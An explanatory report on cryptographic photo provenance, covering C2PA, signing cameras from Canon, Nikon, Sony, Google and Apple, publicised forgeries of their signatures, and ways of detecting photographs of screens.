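Expired credentials don't fit neatly into one row, because a signer who expects to need the record in two years can include a time stamp. Software makers can also act without waiting for C2PA, by having their validators warn users that a displayed location is unprotected or check revocation through the one method allowed.

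C2PA and Adobe do not seem to have answered the analysis point by point in public. In 2025 C2PA said its specification sets requirements for file formats, the tools that create manifests, and validators, so it can't easily treat the behaviour of validators as someone else's responsibility. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.5 came out on 9 October, a week after Buchanan published the lottery ticket, so it is unlikely to have been written in response.

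The team advises against relying on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence until C2PA makes the repairs. That seems right for court cases and financial filings, where someone may have a strong motive to forge and the other side may see only a validator's result. It is probably too strict for journalism, as long as the newsroom treats the credential as one lead among several and independently checks the place and date.

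## Cameras and phones that sign their pictures

The BBC signed the clip from Haiti too late for the signature to reveal that the gunfire came from another source. Capture-time signing would solve this problem because the camera signs the image data when it takes the picture, before anyone can change it.

The argument that such a signature proves a photograph real has four premises:

1. The secret key stays inside the camera.
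2. The key signs only what the camera's own software submits.
3. That software receives image data only from the sensor.
4. The sensor saw the scene, and not a picture of it.

If all four premises are true, a valid signature shows that light from a real scene produced the picture. A forger needs only one to be false. Someone with a stolen key can sign the generated picture B on a laptop. Someone who controls the camera's software can have B signed without seeing the key, and a camera that accepts image data from elsewhere may sign B as if its own sensor had recorded it. Picture D, the photograph of a screen, violates only the fourth premise. Researchers have publicly defeated each of the other three.

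### Friedman's trustworthy camera

Friedman (1993) proposed a camera that signs its pictures in *The trustworthy digital camera*, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before most digital cameras existed. Home computers were making it easy to doctor pictures, and Friedman complained in the abstract that newspapers and magazines already altered every picture to some degree. The examples included cleaning up noise, rearranging city skylines and attaching heads to other people's bodies.

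In Friedman's design, each camera's processor contains its own private key, and its housing displays the matching public key. The camera signs a hash of each image file, and Friedman's patent application (1993) describes how to check the file against that hash. Current cameras still work this way, with certificates added.

In the paper, Friedman concedes that people will always be able to lie with a photograph by using false perspective or a misleading caption, and offers the camera only as a defence against doctoring by computer. But Friedman's 1995 patent filing included techniques against both of these older tricks, so the aim of proving more than that a file is unchanged goes back almost to the start.

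*An Authenticated Camera* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 1996) describes protocols to show that a particular camera took a picture at a particular time and place. The camera has to communicate with a base station before and after a series of pictures. In principle, the two contacts can show that the pictures were taken between them, whereas an ordinary C2PA time stamp shows only that a picture was taken before a certain moment. But the photographer needs a connection and has to plan ahead, which may be one reason why the cameras that went on sale did not work this way.

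### How Canon and Nikon lost their keys

Canon began selling a verification system for some of its professional cameras in the early 2000s. The camera added a code to each picture, and a separate kit checked the code. The code was a keyed hash, which, unlike a digital signature, is made and checked with the same secret. Anyone who learned the secret could therefore produce codes that the kit would accept.

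In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov of the Russian software company ElcomSoft showed that the secret key could be extracted from Canon's cameras. ElcomSoft published obviously false pictures that passed Canon's check, including a Moon landing with a Soviet flag. In at least one version of the system, every camera of a given model had the same key, so extracting it from one camera exposed it for all of them. *Photo Crypto Auth*, a set of online notes about signed photographs, lists the episode as a "signing key leak", though the key came from the cameras themselves, not from anyone at Canon.

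Nikon's Image Authentication system used public-key signatures, so Nikon could distribute checking software without revealing the private key needed to forge them. But in April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the private key from a Nikon camera, and it produced altered pictures that Nikon's software reported as authentic.

Both times, the system failed because the key did not stay inside the camera. ElcomSoft did not need to break the hash functions or the signature algorithm. It believed Canon could do nothing for the models already on sale.

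For future models, Sklyarov recommended doing the calculation in a chip that keeps its secret keys from being read. He also recommended preventing the camera from running anyone else's code, because an intruder could otherwise misuse the chip without opening it. Manufacturers have since done a good deal to follow the first recommendation.

Meanwhile, campaigners kept asking for cameras that sign their pictures. Gregory recalls that WITNESS and its partners wanted an "eyewitness mode" on every camera and talked to most of the big technology companies, including Apple around 2016 and 2017, but were too early.

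### Where the key sits and when the camera signs

According to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, the Leica, Sony and Nikon designs sign pictures with private keys held in secure enclaves, protected hardware that computes signatures on request but does not hand over the key. Google's Pixel 10 uses a separate security chip, the Titan M2, and Lynch and Hanna cite a certification that it strongly resists attempts to extract or tamper with its keys. In November, Templado (2026), in *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine with built-in security*, reported on the Caim 1, a camera still in development for photographers and filmmakers whose selling point is also a chip.

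Starling Lab compares the resulting record to a "birth certificate" that traces back to the sensor, which slightly overstates how far back the record goes. The camera can compute the hash for a C2PA hard binding only once the file exists, and by then it has done all its processing, perhaps including an AI zoom. The third premise therefore covers all the software between the sensor and the finished file, and an error in any of it can let in data that didn't come from the sensor.

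| Maker | First products that sign | Where the key sits | What gets signed | Who recognises the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P, October 2023 | Secure hardware in the camera | Finished file | Tools that still use C2PA's interim list |
| Sony | α1 and α7S III, March 2024 | Secure hardware in the camera | Finished JPEG or raw file | Sony's own service, for proof of capture |
| Canon | EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, July 2025 | Unclear | Finished file | Canon's own system |
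| Nikon | Z6III, August 2025 | Secure hardware in the camera | Finished file | Nobody should, since Nikon revoked the certificates |
| Google | Pixel 10, September 2025 | Titan M2 security chip | Finished JPEG | Tools that use C2PA's official list |
| Samsung | AI editing on Galaxy phones, January 2025 | Unclear | Pictures changed with the phone's AI tools | Tools that still use C2PA's interim list |

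Android Authority mentions Samsung's Galaxy S25 as another phone that uses C2PA, but unlike the others, it signs pictures through Photo Assist, its AI editing tool. These signatures can show that AI was involved in a picture, but they don't help the owner of an unedited photograph prove that it is unedited. Succinct's *FAQs* rates Samsung's version as less useful than Google's for a similar reason, though Succinct has its own signing app to promote.

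Apple's new camera mode signs much earlier in the process, at the level of the sensor's pixels, which leaves less software to trust.

The Pixel can also issue a signed time stamp without a connection the moment someone takes a picture. Lynch and Hanna describe a clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the one the user can set. The phone synchronises this clock while online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on. This is far more convenient than Schneier's base station, but nothing independent confirms the time, because it comes from the same phone that signs the picture. Buchanan is "highly sceptical" of this clock but has not tested it.

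### Signatures that only the maker accepts

A signature is of little use to a newspaper that can't check it. By late 2026 no dedicated camera had passed C2PA's conformance program. The Pixel camera app had passed, as had the camera app on some Vivo phones and ProofMode, a capture app that grew out of work by WITNESS and the Guardian Project. Phones are therefore ahead of professional cameras in conformance, even though press photographers were the original customers.

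Leica's certificates are on C2PA's frozen interim list, and Quinn (2025) explained in a presentation for the IPTC that nobody can renew them. Google Search and Verify both use that list, so they can still recognise pictures from Leica cameras. Validators that use only the official list won't treat those pictures as trusted. Unless Leica gets its cameras through the program, no validator will trust pictures taken after the certificates expire.

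Sony has sat on C2PA's steering committee since March 2022 and now co-chairs the coalition, but its cameras depend on Sony's own trust list. The C2PA certificates that Sony provides can sign any file, so they can't show on their own that a camera produced it. Sony therefore adds a signature of its own. Ordinary C2PA tools can't check that signature, so a newspaper that wants to know whether a Sony camera took a picture has to ask Sony.

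Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists a signing licence at $24.99 a year, for still images only. An additional plan, free for one report a month, lets customers upload a picture and get a web page with the verification results, including a check that the subject was three-dimensional. Sony warns in a footnote that the service verifies how a photo was created but not whether claims about what it shows are true, and C2PA's website would benefit from a similar warning.

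Canon also runs its own list and checking system. A picture desk that receives signed files from Leica, Sony, Canon and Google therefore needs several tools and has to know which one gives a meaningful result for each camera, a problem C2PA set out to prevent.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon was the first camera manufacturer to join C2PA, in 2021, according to its Authenticity Service page. It did not release its signing feature until August 2025, in new firmware for the Z6III. According to Nikon's announcement, owners had to request a certificate through the company's cloud service and load it into the camera.

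Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III lasted about a week. The firmware was dated 27 August, and Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September, according to an e-mail to its registered customers that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Adam Horshack, a photographer who writes on camera forums, had publicly described the problem the day before, in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

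The Z6III can blend several exposures into one picture, and the photographer can use an existing file as one of them. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera did not check whether that file was authentic. It then signed the blended picture as one it had taken. Horshack's first demonstration was a picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!", which passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

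This first picture was arguably still a photograph, since it began as a photograph of a screen. Horshack's next picture showed a pug flying an aeroplane, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes it as an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Its signature was valid even though no sensor had recorded any part of the scene.

The scheme assumes that the camera's software receives only sensor data, and here that assumption failed. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* stresses that Horshack did not have to crack the camera's cryptography. The key stayed where Nikon had put it, and Nikon's own firmware, running as written, requested the signature. SoftwareSeni's *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* calls the incident a failure of "hardware key management", which seems wrong, because storing the key more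 securely would not have stopped the camera from signing the pug image.

Z System User admits that most people would never attempt anything so convoluted, but argues that authentication has to be completely secure against such edge cases. That is a harsh standard for a device with hundreds of functions, though a lower one probably wouldn't be enough, because people who forge news pictures are more likely than most to try such a workaround. The flaw looks fairly easy to fix. The firmware could refuse to sign a picture unless every part of it came from the camera's own sensor, or it could record in the manifest that the camera used an outside file.

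The pictures and cameras already in circulation were harder to deal with. Nikon suspended the service and apologised in a notice that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). But PetaPixel pointed out that the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, so a Z6III that already had one could go on signing. Nikon then told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. This took away the credentials of genuine photographs as well as those of the pug picture, although there can't have been many because the feature was so new. Some validators continued to accept the pug picture's signature after the revocation.

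### The Pixel signs for an intruder

Google's design is much harder to attack than the Z6III was. Rita El Khoury of Android Authority tried some basic ways of passing off an AI-edited picture as a Pixel 10 photograph, and all of them failed. Google relies on the security chip and attestation to protect against more advanced attacks.

Attestation works roughly as follows. As the phone starts, it builds up a chain of evidence from the hardware to the operating system. When the camera app wants a new key, the chip generates one, and the phone sends Google a signed report. According to Lynch and Hanna, Google can tell from the report that:

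- the phone is a genuine device;
- it started up securely, with an approved version of Android;
- its software received its last security update at a certain time;
- the app that asked for the key is a registered one;
- the key was created inside the chip.

The report identifies the kind of phone and app but not the owner, which is how Google avoids asking photographers for an account.

This catches the usual way of taking over an Android phone, which is to unlock the start-up software and install a modified system. The report then shows that the start-up software is unlocked, and Google refuses to issue a certificate. It also hinders anyone who just writes a fake camera app.

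The forgery that Buchanan reported in August 2026 depends on taking control in a different way, by exploiting a flaw after the phone has started normally. The start-up software is still locked, the system files are still Google's, and the date of the last update has not changed. Everything in the phone's report is accurate, but the report no longer shows that the phone is trustworthy, because it describes how the phone started rather than who controls it now.

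The chip still protects the key at that point, but it receives requests through the operating system and signs a short string of data derived from a hash. That string doesn't show whether the picture came from the sensor or from an image generator. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore make a request in the camera app's name and get a valid signature.

The Pixel's signatures relied on the key signing only what the camera's own software submitted, and that assumption failed. Sklyarov had warned about this misuse in 2010, though the Pixel had followed the other half of the advice very well.

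Buchanan signed a video as well as the AI-generated picture, and YouTube labelled the video "captured with a camera". Google removed the label the same day, apparently by hand. Buchanan chose the Pixel because its camera app had the top security rating, and had reported the problem at least 90 days earlier. Other Android camera apps share the underlying weakness because they depend on the same attestation or on a related Google service.

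### What updates and revocation can repair

Google did not dispute the finding, but it closed Buchanan's report as "Won't fix (infeasible)", saying that a real fix would require an impractical redesign of the operating system. Lynch and Hanna had made a similar but milder point a year earlier, writing that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, which in turn depends on both having the latest security patches.

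The best defence of the design is that most flaws that let an attacker take over a phone are useful only for a limited time. Once the manufacturer learns of a flaw, it sends out an update. The attestation report includes the date of the phone's last update, so Google can refuse certificates to phones that have not installed the fix. A forger would then need a new flaw every few months, which should keep the supply of false signatures small.

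The first of Buchanan's three objections is that updates don't always arrive in time. When the post appeared, anyone could download software that could take over fully updated Pixels. While that software worked, almost anybody could carry out an attack that had previously needed a specialist. Buchanan partly blames AI tools for how quickly people now find such flaws.

Governments and companies that break into phones for the police also collect security flaws and keep them secret so that updates don't remove them. Buchanan thinks these are exactly the organisations that should not be able to forge photographs. This seems to be the most serious objection, because a camera's signature would matter most on a picture of an alleged war crime or a beaten prisoner, and in those cases the other side is most likely to have a collection of secret flaws.

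Finally, some attacks target the hardware. Buchanan's first forgeries used one that needs only cheap equipment and generally works regardless of the phone's updates. Buchanan acknowledges that it stopped working on a low-priced Samsung phone after an update switched on an extra layer of protection, though it still worked on Pixels. Phone makers can evidently use software to make hardware attacks harder, but Buchanan doubts that they can rule them out.

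Revocation is the other half of the defence, and how well it works depends on how many pictures share a key. Revoking a key in the old Canon system would have discredited every camera of that model. Nikon in 2025 could at least withdraw all its certificates and start again. Google uses a separate certificate for each picture, so withdrawing one harms no honest photographer but leaves the forger's other pictures untouched. Google also keeps no logs of information, such as IP addresses, that could connect a certificate with a user. It could stop issuing certificates to a vulnerable model, but this would also deny them to honest owners and would not affect forgeries already in circulation.

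Buchanan's conclusion in October that the camera's signature is "approximately worthless" is close to the truth for a disputed picture with a powerful interest behind it, but too strong in general. Hardly anyone who posts a holiday picture, sells a used car or sends an insurer a photograph of a dented door has taken over a phone's operating system, and someone who only generates an image will not get a valid Pixel signature on it. An insurer can reasonably give the signature some weight on a small claim. A court deciding whether a soldier shot a civilian should try to find out who had the phone, and should obtain the phone itself if it can.

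Buchanan's criticism applies to Android, where different companies often make the chip, the phone and the operating system. Before Apple announced its own system, Buchanan expected Apple's control over all three to give it a significant advantage, and thought forgers might then find it easiest to photograph a screen.

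## Signing inside the image sensor

The Pixel's security chip signed Buchanan's forgery because nothing in a signing request shows whether the picture came from the camera. If the private key and the signing circuit are instead inside the image sensor, which captures the picture itself, an intruder who controls the operating system can make the sensor take a photograph but can't give it a finished picture to sign.

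On 9 September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max that is based on this idea (Apple, 2026).

### Why a signature on raw data isn't enough

A signing camera normally relies on the key signing only what the camera's software submits, and on that software receiving image data only from the sensor. Signing inside the sensor replaces these two assumptions with one about hardware, that the sensor signs only what its own cells have measured. If an intruder alters the data after it leaves the sensor, the signature no longer matches. The other two assumptions remain, that nobody has extracted the key and that the camera was not pointed at a screen.

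Signing early also protects against an attack that doesn't involve the operating system. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that the standard connection between a sensor and a processor carries pixel data without encryption or authentication. Hardware attached to that connection can substitute its own pictures, and a camera that signs later will sign the substitutes.

But the sensor's signature covers only raw values. Software must convert them into a viewable picture, and the finished JPEG has different bytes. If the phone's ordinary software did the conversion, an intruder could replace the picture during it, and a reader who received only the JPEG couldn't detect the change.

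Apple has its own servers process the signed raw data from the sensor. It calls this data a "digital negative" and the processing "development", as in a film lab. A photographer could instead publish the signed data and let readers process it, but a 48-megapixel sensor produces 72 megabytes per picture at 12 bits per cell. Every file would also carry a signature from the same sensor, so strangers could link the photographer's pictures to one another.

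### From digital negative to reference image

Each sensor generates its own private key when the factory first initialises it. According to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, the private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies only the public key. A factory record shows which sensor belongs to which phone.

When the owner selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state. In this state, it signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its firmware (the built-in program that runs it) can't change the values. The signature also covers the sensor's own metadata and a recent time token, which sets the earliest possible time of capture.

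The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, signs information that comes from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of a digital zoom. Apple stresses that these values can't alter the pixels. Gregory notes that the zoom and exposure values come from software, so they probably deserve a little less trust than the pixels. A wrong value could make the picture's crop or description misleading, but it couldn't add anything to the scene.

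The digital negative stays on the phone until the owner chooses to develop it. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data it processes. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone and that the software handling the image is approved, and produce a JPEG. Gregory says the servers apply only the processing needed to make the picture viewable.

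Finally, Apple's signing service signs the JPEG. The same Apple signature appears on every reference image, so it doesn't identify the phone or the photographer. It combines RSA-3072, a conventional algorithm, with ML-DSA-87, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A forger would normally have to break both, which matters for a picture that someone may want to check in thirty years.

| Stage | Where it happens | What gets signed | Whose signature |
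|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Image sensor | Raw pixels, sensor metadata, earlier time token | The individual sensor's |
| Camera settings | Secure Enclave | Zoom boundaries, focal length, exposure | The individual phone's |
| Development | Private Cloud Compute | Nothing yet; the servers check the first two signatures | None |
| Release | Apple's signing service | Finished JPEG | Apple's, the same for every phone |

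The owner can edit the ordinary photograph freely while the reference image stays fixed, and the Photos app can show both for comparison. If someone removed a person from picture A to make picture C, the person would still be in A's reference image. This helps only if the photographer made a reference image and the reader can see it.

A reader can check Apple's signature on the JPEG, but the sensor's signature is in the negative. After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it. Once it is erased, the owner has to trust Apple that a sensor signed the original data, so keeping the negative is worthwhile for anyone who has photographed a possible crime.

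### Can outsiders check the servers?

On launch day, the software developer Michael Tsai wrote that he didn't see why the feature needed Apple's servers (*iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, 2026). Apple's design post, published six days later, gives two reasons. An intruder who has taken over a phone can't interfere with processing on a server, and a server can put the same signature on everyone's pictures.

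This requires trusting the software on the servers instead of the phone. Apple says experts can examine that software to verify that developing a negative doesn't alter it. They have good reason to do so, because Apple's newest software for raw files uses a machine-learning model for demosaicing.

The software may be harder to examine than Apple's description suggests. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) studied the system as a cloud service for AI, before Reference Image existed. Apple did not provide reproducible builds, which would let an outsider compile the source code and confirm that the result is identical to the program on the servers. The compiled programs also lacked symbols, the internal names that help an analyst work out what each part does. Experts can still work out what such programs do, but the process is slow, and Apple itself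 required the processing to be "publicly verifiable".

An audit report from Apple (2026), for the year ending in April 2026, covers the company's controls over the system that sets up the servers. The report predates Reference Image, and good controls over server setup are little evidence of what the development software does to a picture.

### Working out when the camera took the picture

Unlike an ordinary C2PA time stamp, Apple's system gives an earliest time as well as a latest one.

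The phone regularly requests a signed token from Apple's time service and keeps the latest one. Apple says the phone makes this request every 15 minutes on average, depending on the network. A token can't exist before the time written on it, so if the sensor's signature covers a token from 10:00, the sensor must have signed after 10:00. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest time the sensor could have signed.

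Suppose one token arrives at 10:00, the photographer takes picture A at 10:07, and the next token arrives at 10:09. The tokens show only that the capture took place between 10:00 and 10:09, so 10:01 would fit the proof as well as 10:07.

Now suppose the flood has knocked out the mobile network. The phone received its last token at 10:00 on Monday, the photographer takes A at 10:07 on Tuesday, and the phone reconnects at 10:00 on Wednesday. The phone can then add the second token, so the picture still gets a valid record, but the record only shows that it was taken sometime in those 48 hours. That interval is too long for an investigator who needs to know whether Mill Street flooded before or after a dam upstream opened its gates.

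The Pixel's secure clock would have given a single time even without a connection. Apple's method is less precise offline, but it doesn't rely on the phone's clock. As long as Apple's time service gives the correct time and the sensor's key is secret, the interval will contain the true time, though staying offline can widen it. The sensor would have signed a photograph of last year's flood together with a token from last year, so a newer second token could not make the photograph look like this morning's. This only helps if the viewer displays both times.

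The time interval would expose the false date in picture E's caption but not the false town, because Reference Image doesn't rely on location. Gregory approves of leaving location out, since it can be inaccurate and can endanger the photographer.

### Fraud scores and revocation

The checks described so far are cryptographic, so each either passes or fails. If the keys stay secret and the hardware works as designed, the generated picture B can't become a reference image. In case either condition fails, Apple's Private Cloud Compute also gives each image a confidence score, based on whether the raw data have the physical characteristics Apple expects from its sensors.

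The score could catch forgeries that have valid signatures. If someone extracted the key from a sensor, as ElcomSoft did with Canon and Nikon cameras, they could sign false data, but the data might not look like a real sensor's output. However, an AI model computes the score as a probability, so it can miss a good imitation or cast doubt on a genuine photograph.

Apple keeps the workings of this model private. Gregory finds that defensible because publishing them would help forgers. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to estimate how often the model is wrong. Even if it wrongly flagged only one genuine reference image in 10,000, that would be about 100 in every million.

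The system also keeps a running score for each sensor. If a series of pictures deviates too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke every reference image from that sensor. It can also revoke a single image. TechSpot reports that Apple can do either without viewing the photographs.

If a forger's pictures all came from the same sensor, Apple can withdraw them without affecting other owners. This is a clear improvement on what Nikon and Google can do.

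To do this, Apple's system must keep some link between pictures and sensors that the public can't see. 9to5Mac, which examined a test version of iOS 27, reported that the servers send some sensor information and metadata back to Apple, but not the photograph. The photographer's anonymity therefore depends partly on Apple's cloud, one of the objections developers raise in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

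Revoking a whole sensor can also hurt honest people. 9to5Mac found that Apple may revoke earlier authentications if it decides a sensor has been compromised. If a journalist sells a phone and the buyer tampers with it, the journalist's old pictures could lose their authentication too, unless Apple limits the revocation by date. Apple supplies the viewing software itself, so it should find it easier than C2PA does to ensure that viewers check for revocation.

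### One camera, two phones and one company

Gregory considers this the most reliable capture method yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality, and praises Apple for protecting photographers' identities and planning how to respond to a failure. That seems right for the path from the sensor to the JPEG, though the judgement is based on Apple's design and not on a test. But "reality" is too strong a word, because Picture D, the photograph of a screen, passes every cryptographic check. Gregory notes that Apple's design post does not specify whether the fraud analysis looks for such pictures. The developers in InfoQ's report raised the same problem and questioned whether the feature suits identity checks. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) adds that the feature can't show whether somebody staged the scene.

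The bigger limitation for now is that very few photographs will have a reference image. The cheaper of the two phones starts at $1,199, and Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* list the feature only for the main camera, not the ultra-wide or the telephoto. A photographer keeping a safe distance from riot police would probably want the telephoto, but would have to use digital zoom on the main camera to get a reference image.

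The mode was off by default in the test version, and owners have to select it before taking the picture. A press photographer can make a habit of that, but a passer-by who suddenly sees a shooting probably won't think of it. iClarified also reported that at launch the feature was unavailable in China and iPhones sold in the European Union could not capture reference images, although people there could develop and view them.

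The system also depends entirely on Apple, which certifies the sensor's key, issues the time tokens, develops the negative, scores it, signs the result and decides what to revoke. This should prevent some of the contradictory results that C2PA validators produce. But if Apple makes a mistake, or a government forces it to misuse the system, no other organisation is involved that could object. The common signature adds to the risk because, as with Canon's old system, a great many pictures may depend on a single secret, although Apple keeps it on its own servers rather than in cameras that anyone can buy and take apart.

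Reference Image also fits poorly with the tools that newsrooms already have. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, based on the test version before launch, reported that Apple's approach did not use C2PA and warned of a closed system. Apple's design post criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching their records after capture, when someone may already have tampered with the picture. That criticism applies to the Nikon Z6III and the Pixel, but a picture desk that receives files from several brands now needs another way to check them. An editing program could list a reference image as an ingredient in a C2PA manifest, but a validator that doesn't recognise Apple's signature would presumably treat the image as a file without a history.

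Apple has announced programming interfaces in iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) explains that other companies' apps can use them to display reference images. MacRumors also mentions planned support for SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures. All three operating systems are Apple's, so a newsroom that works on Windows, or a reader with an Android phone, would need some other viewer.

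### Signing Right Away

Jang's proposal addresses Tsai's question differently, by developing the picture on the phone. It protects the connection between the sensor and the main processor, then does everything else in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the operating system.

The sensor and the processor first confirm each other's identity, which keeps out substitute hardware. The sensor then encrypts the image data and adds a code to each packet or frame so that the processor can detect any change. A counter prevents anyone from recording a genuine frame and resending it later. Software in the isolated area then turns the data into a JPEG, writes a C2PA manifest and signs it with the phone's private key. The photographer doesn't have to upload anything, and ordinary C2PA tools can read the result.

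The drawback is that only someone with the secret key can check the sensor's code, as with Canon's. Readers see the processor's signature instead, and an intruder who got into the isolated area could have a different picture signed. Apple's sensor makes a true digital signature, which a distant server can check without trusting the phone's processor. Jang also wants each phone to sign with its own key as evidence of authorship, which would let strangers link a photographer's pictures to one another.

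Jang built and measured only part of the system. The prototype used a small Sony camera module, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi single-board computer. It calculated the codes that protect the image data, but did not include the isolated area. The programmable chip needed about ten million clock cycles for one frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels. Video at 30 frames a second would need a clock speed of at least 300 MHz, more than the design could reach on that chip.

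Jang concludes that the system needs dedicated cryptographic circuits. Single photographs would be less demanding than video, but still slow. At 100 MHz, a frame of that size would take a tenth of a second. A 48-megapixel picture has about 20 times as many pixels, so it would take roughly two seconds if time scales with pixel count.

The rest is a five-stage plan that ends with a secure capture mode on a commercial phone. Jang reports no test of the complete system against an attacker. Much of the necessary hardware already exists. In October 2024 the MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets the standard for the sensor connection, released similar protections for cameras in cars. Truepic, a company that sells photo authentication, had already used the isolated area in Qualcomm's phone chips to sign pictures. Jang therefore dropped an earlier plan to design a custom chip and now proposes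 to run the system as firmware on phones that already have such hardware. This would require chip and phone makers to cooperate.

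## Photographs of screens, prints and staged scenes

Signing inside the sensor stops someone from feeding a false picture into the camera as data, but it doesn't stop them from photographing one on a screen or in print. Every signature on picture D, the photograph of a screen showing the generated flood, can be correct even though Mill Street was dry.

Photographing a screen in this way is called recapture, a term that also covers photographs of prints and projections. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full recaptures, in which the displayed picture fills the frame, from partial ones, such as a real person standing in front of a screen that shows the flood. Many recaptures are harmless. Viewers aren't fooled if they can see the edge of the television, and someone who photographs a news broadcast may not intend to deceive anyone.

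When the screen's edge is out of frame, people seem unable to tell a recaptured photograph from an original. Liu and colleagues showed 43 university students eight original photographs and eight recaptured from large, high-quality televisions. The students knew that some were recaptures but classified only 50.15% correctly, about what guessing would give. They recognised 44% of the recaptures and apparently 56% of the originals. (The paper gives 56% as the rate of false alarms, but that doesn't fit the overall score.) They might have done better on a larger screen than the 14-inch laptop they used, but many people see news pictures on phones, which are smaller still.

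Recapture takes more work than making a fake on a computer, because somebody has to set up a screen and a camera. That should discourage mass production, but it may not deter a forger who needs only one picture.

### What gives a recapture away

A photograph of a screen differs physically from a photograph of a street, even if viewers can't see the difference. Researchers have tried to use several clues to tell the two apart.

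| Clue | What recapture does | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness | Puts the whole scene on one surface | A depth measurement at the time of capture |
| Focus | Puts near and far objects at the same focusing distance, and blurs edges a second time | The lens's focusing distance, or edges that compression hasn't damaged |
| Screen pixels | Can produce moiré, a ripple pattern that appears when the screen's grid overlaps the sensor's | A detailed picture with little compression |
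| Reflections | Can add glare from the screen or paper | Visible highlights, or a flash to produce them |
| Colour | Shifts colours and applies tone mapping twice | Some idea of how the camera normally renders a scene |

Moiré used to be a favourite clue, but it is becoming less reliable. Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating S-RAHA*, note that high-resolution and OLED displays leave less of it. Liu and colleagues add that most moiré detectors need training on the exact model of display, which is hard to keep up as new models come out.

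*Domain Generalization for Document Authentication against Practical Recapturing Attacks* (2021) mentions a scheme from Alibaba that uses the phone's built-in flash to detect recaptures. This may work at close range, such as for a document on a desk, but a phone's flash can't light a whole street.

### Sony's depth check

Sony already sells cameras that record depth information in the metadata of signed pictures, which makes it possible to check whether the subject was flat. Sony says the sensor captures both the image and the depth along a "single light axis", which presumably means through the same lens. This avoids the error that can arise when a phone with a separate depth sensor has to line up two slightly different views.

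Sony doesn't explain how the sensor measures depth. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* connects the check with Focus Map, a feature that shows which parts of a scene are in focus. If the depth comes from the autofocus system, the check probably works best at short range, because autofocus on the sensor usually compares the views through opposite sides of the lens, and these are almost identical for distant objects. Sony gives no maximum distance, so it is unclear how well the check would work on a flood photographed from the far end of a long street.

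As of May 2026, Sony listed ten camera models in its α and FX series that sign both photographs and video. An eleventh, the PXW-Z300 camcorder, signs video but does not support the depth check. The system accepts JPEG and raw photographs. Most models are limited to MP4 video below a certain data rate, and 8K recordings don't qualify on any model. News organisations can have both photographs and video checked, but Sony's version for other photographers covers only photographs.

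Only customers of Sony's verification service can check the depth data, as with its camera signature. News organisations do so through Sony's paid Image Validation Site. A newspaper without a subscription can't use the depth data unless the photographer supplies a verification report. A sample screen on Sony's website shows the depth map next to the photograph, so a picture editor can examine the map as well as the verdict.

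Sony calls the check highly accurate but gives no error rates, and its published trials with partners don't provide them either. IBTimes UK's *Sony Introduces In-Camera Authenticity Tech To Combat Fake AI Images* describes an October 2023 field test with the software company Camera Bits, which covered capture authentication and workflow. TV Technology's *Sony Launches Video-Compatible Camera Authenticity Solution for News Organizations and Broadcasters* mentions that Sony also reported validating the authenticity of video with the BBC's research department. That was a joint trial, not an independent test. Picture editors need to know how many screens the check misses and how often it rejects a genuine flat subject, such as a mural. Until someone publishes those figures, a pass is useful evidence but not proof.

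### Checks in capture apps

Secure capture apps take the picture themselves instead of accepting an existing file, and Gregory notes that they have long checked for recapture. One of the best known is Truepic Vision, which companies use for remote inspections. Truepic's *Fraud Prevention And Detection* lists a "picture of a picture" check for screens and printed photos. The app also runs a reverse image search, which Truepic says covers the internet and earlier submissions. The search could catch a claimant who photographs a website's picture of somebody else's damaged car, but not one who uses a newly generated picture.

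Truepic also confirms the time with an outside authority and looks for signs of a falsified location. These data can help expose a recapture, since a photograph of Mill Street on a television across town should have the wrong coordinates. Liu and colleagues caution that time and location data don't help when the picture itself doesn't suggest either, and that GPS is unavailable indoors and can be spoofed.

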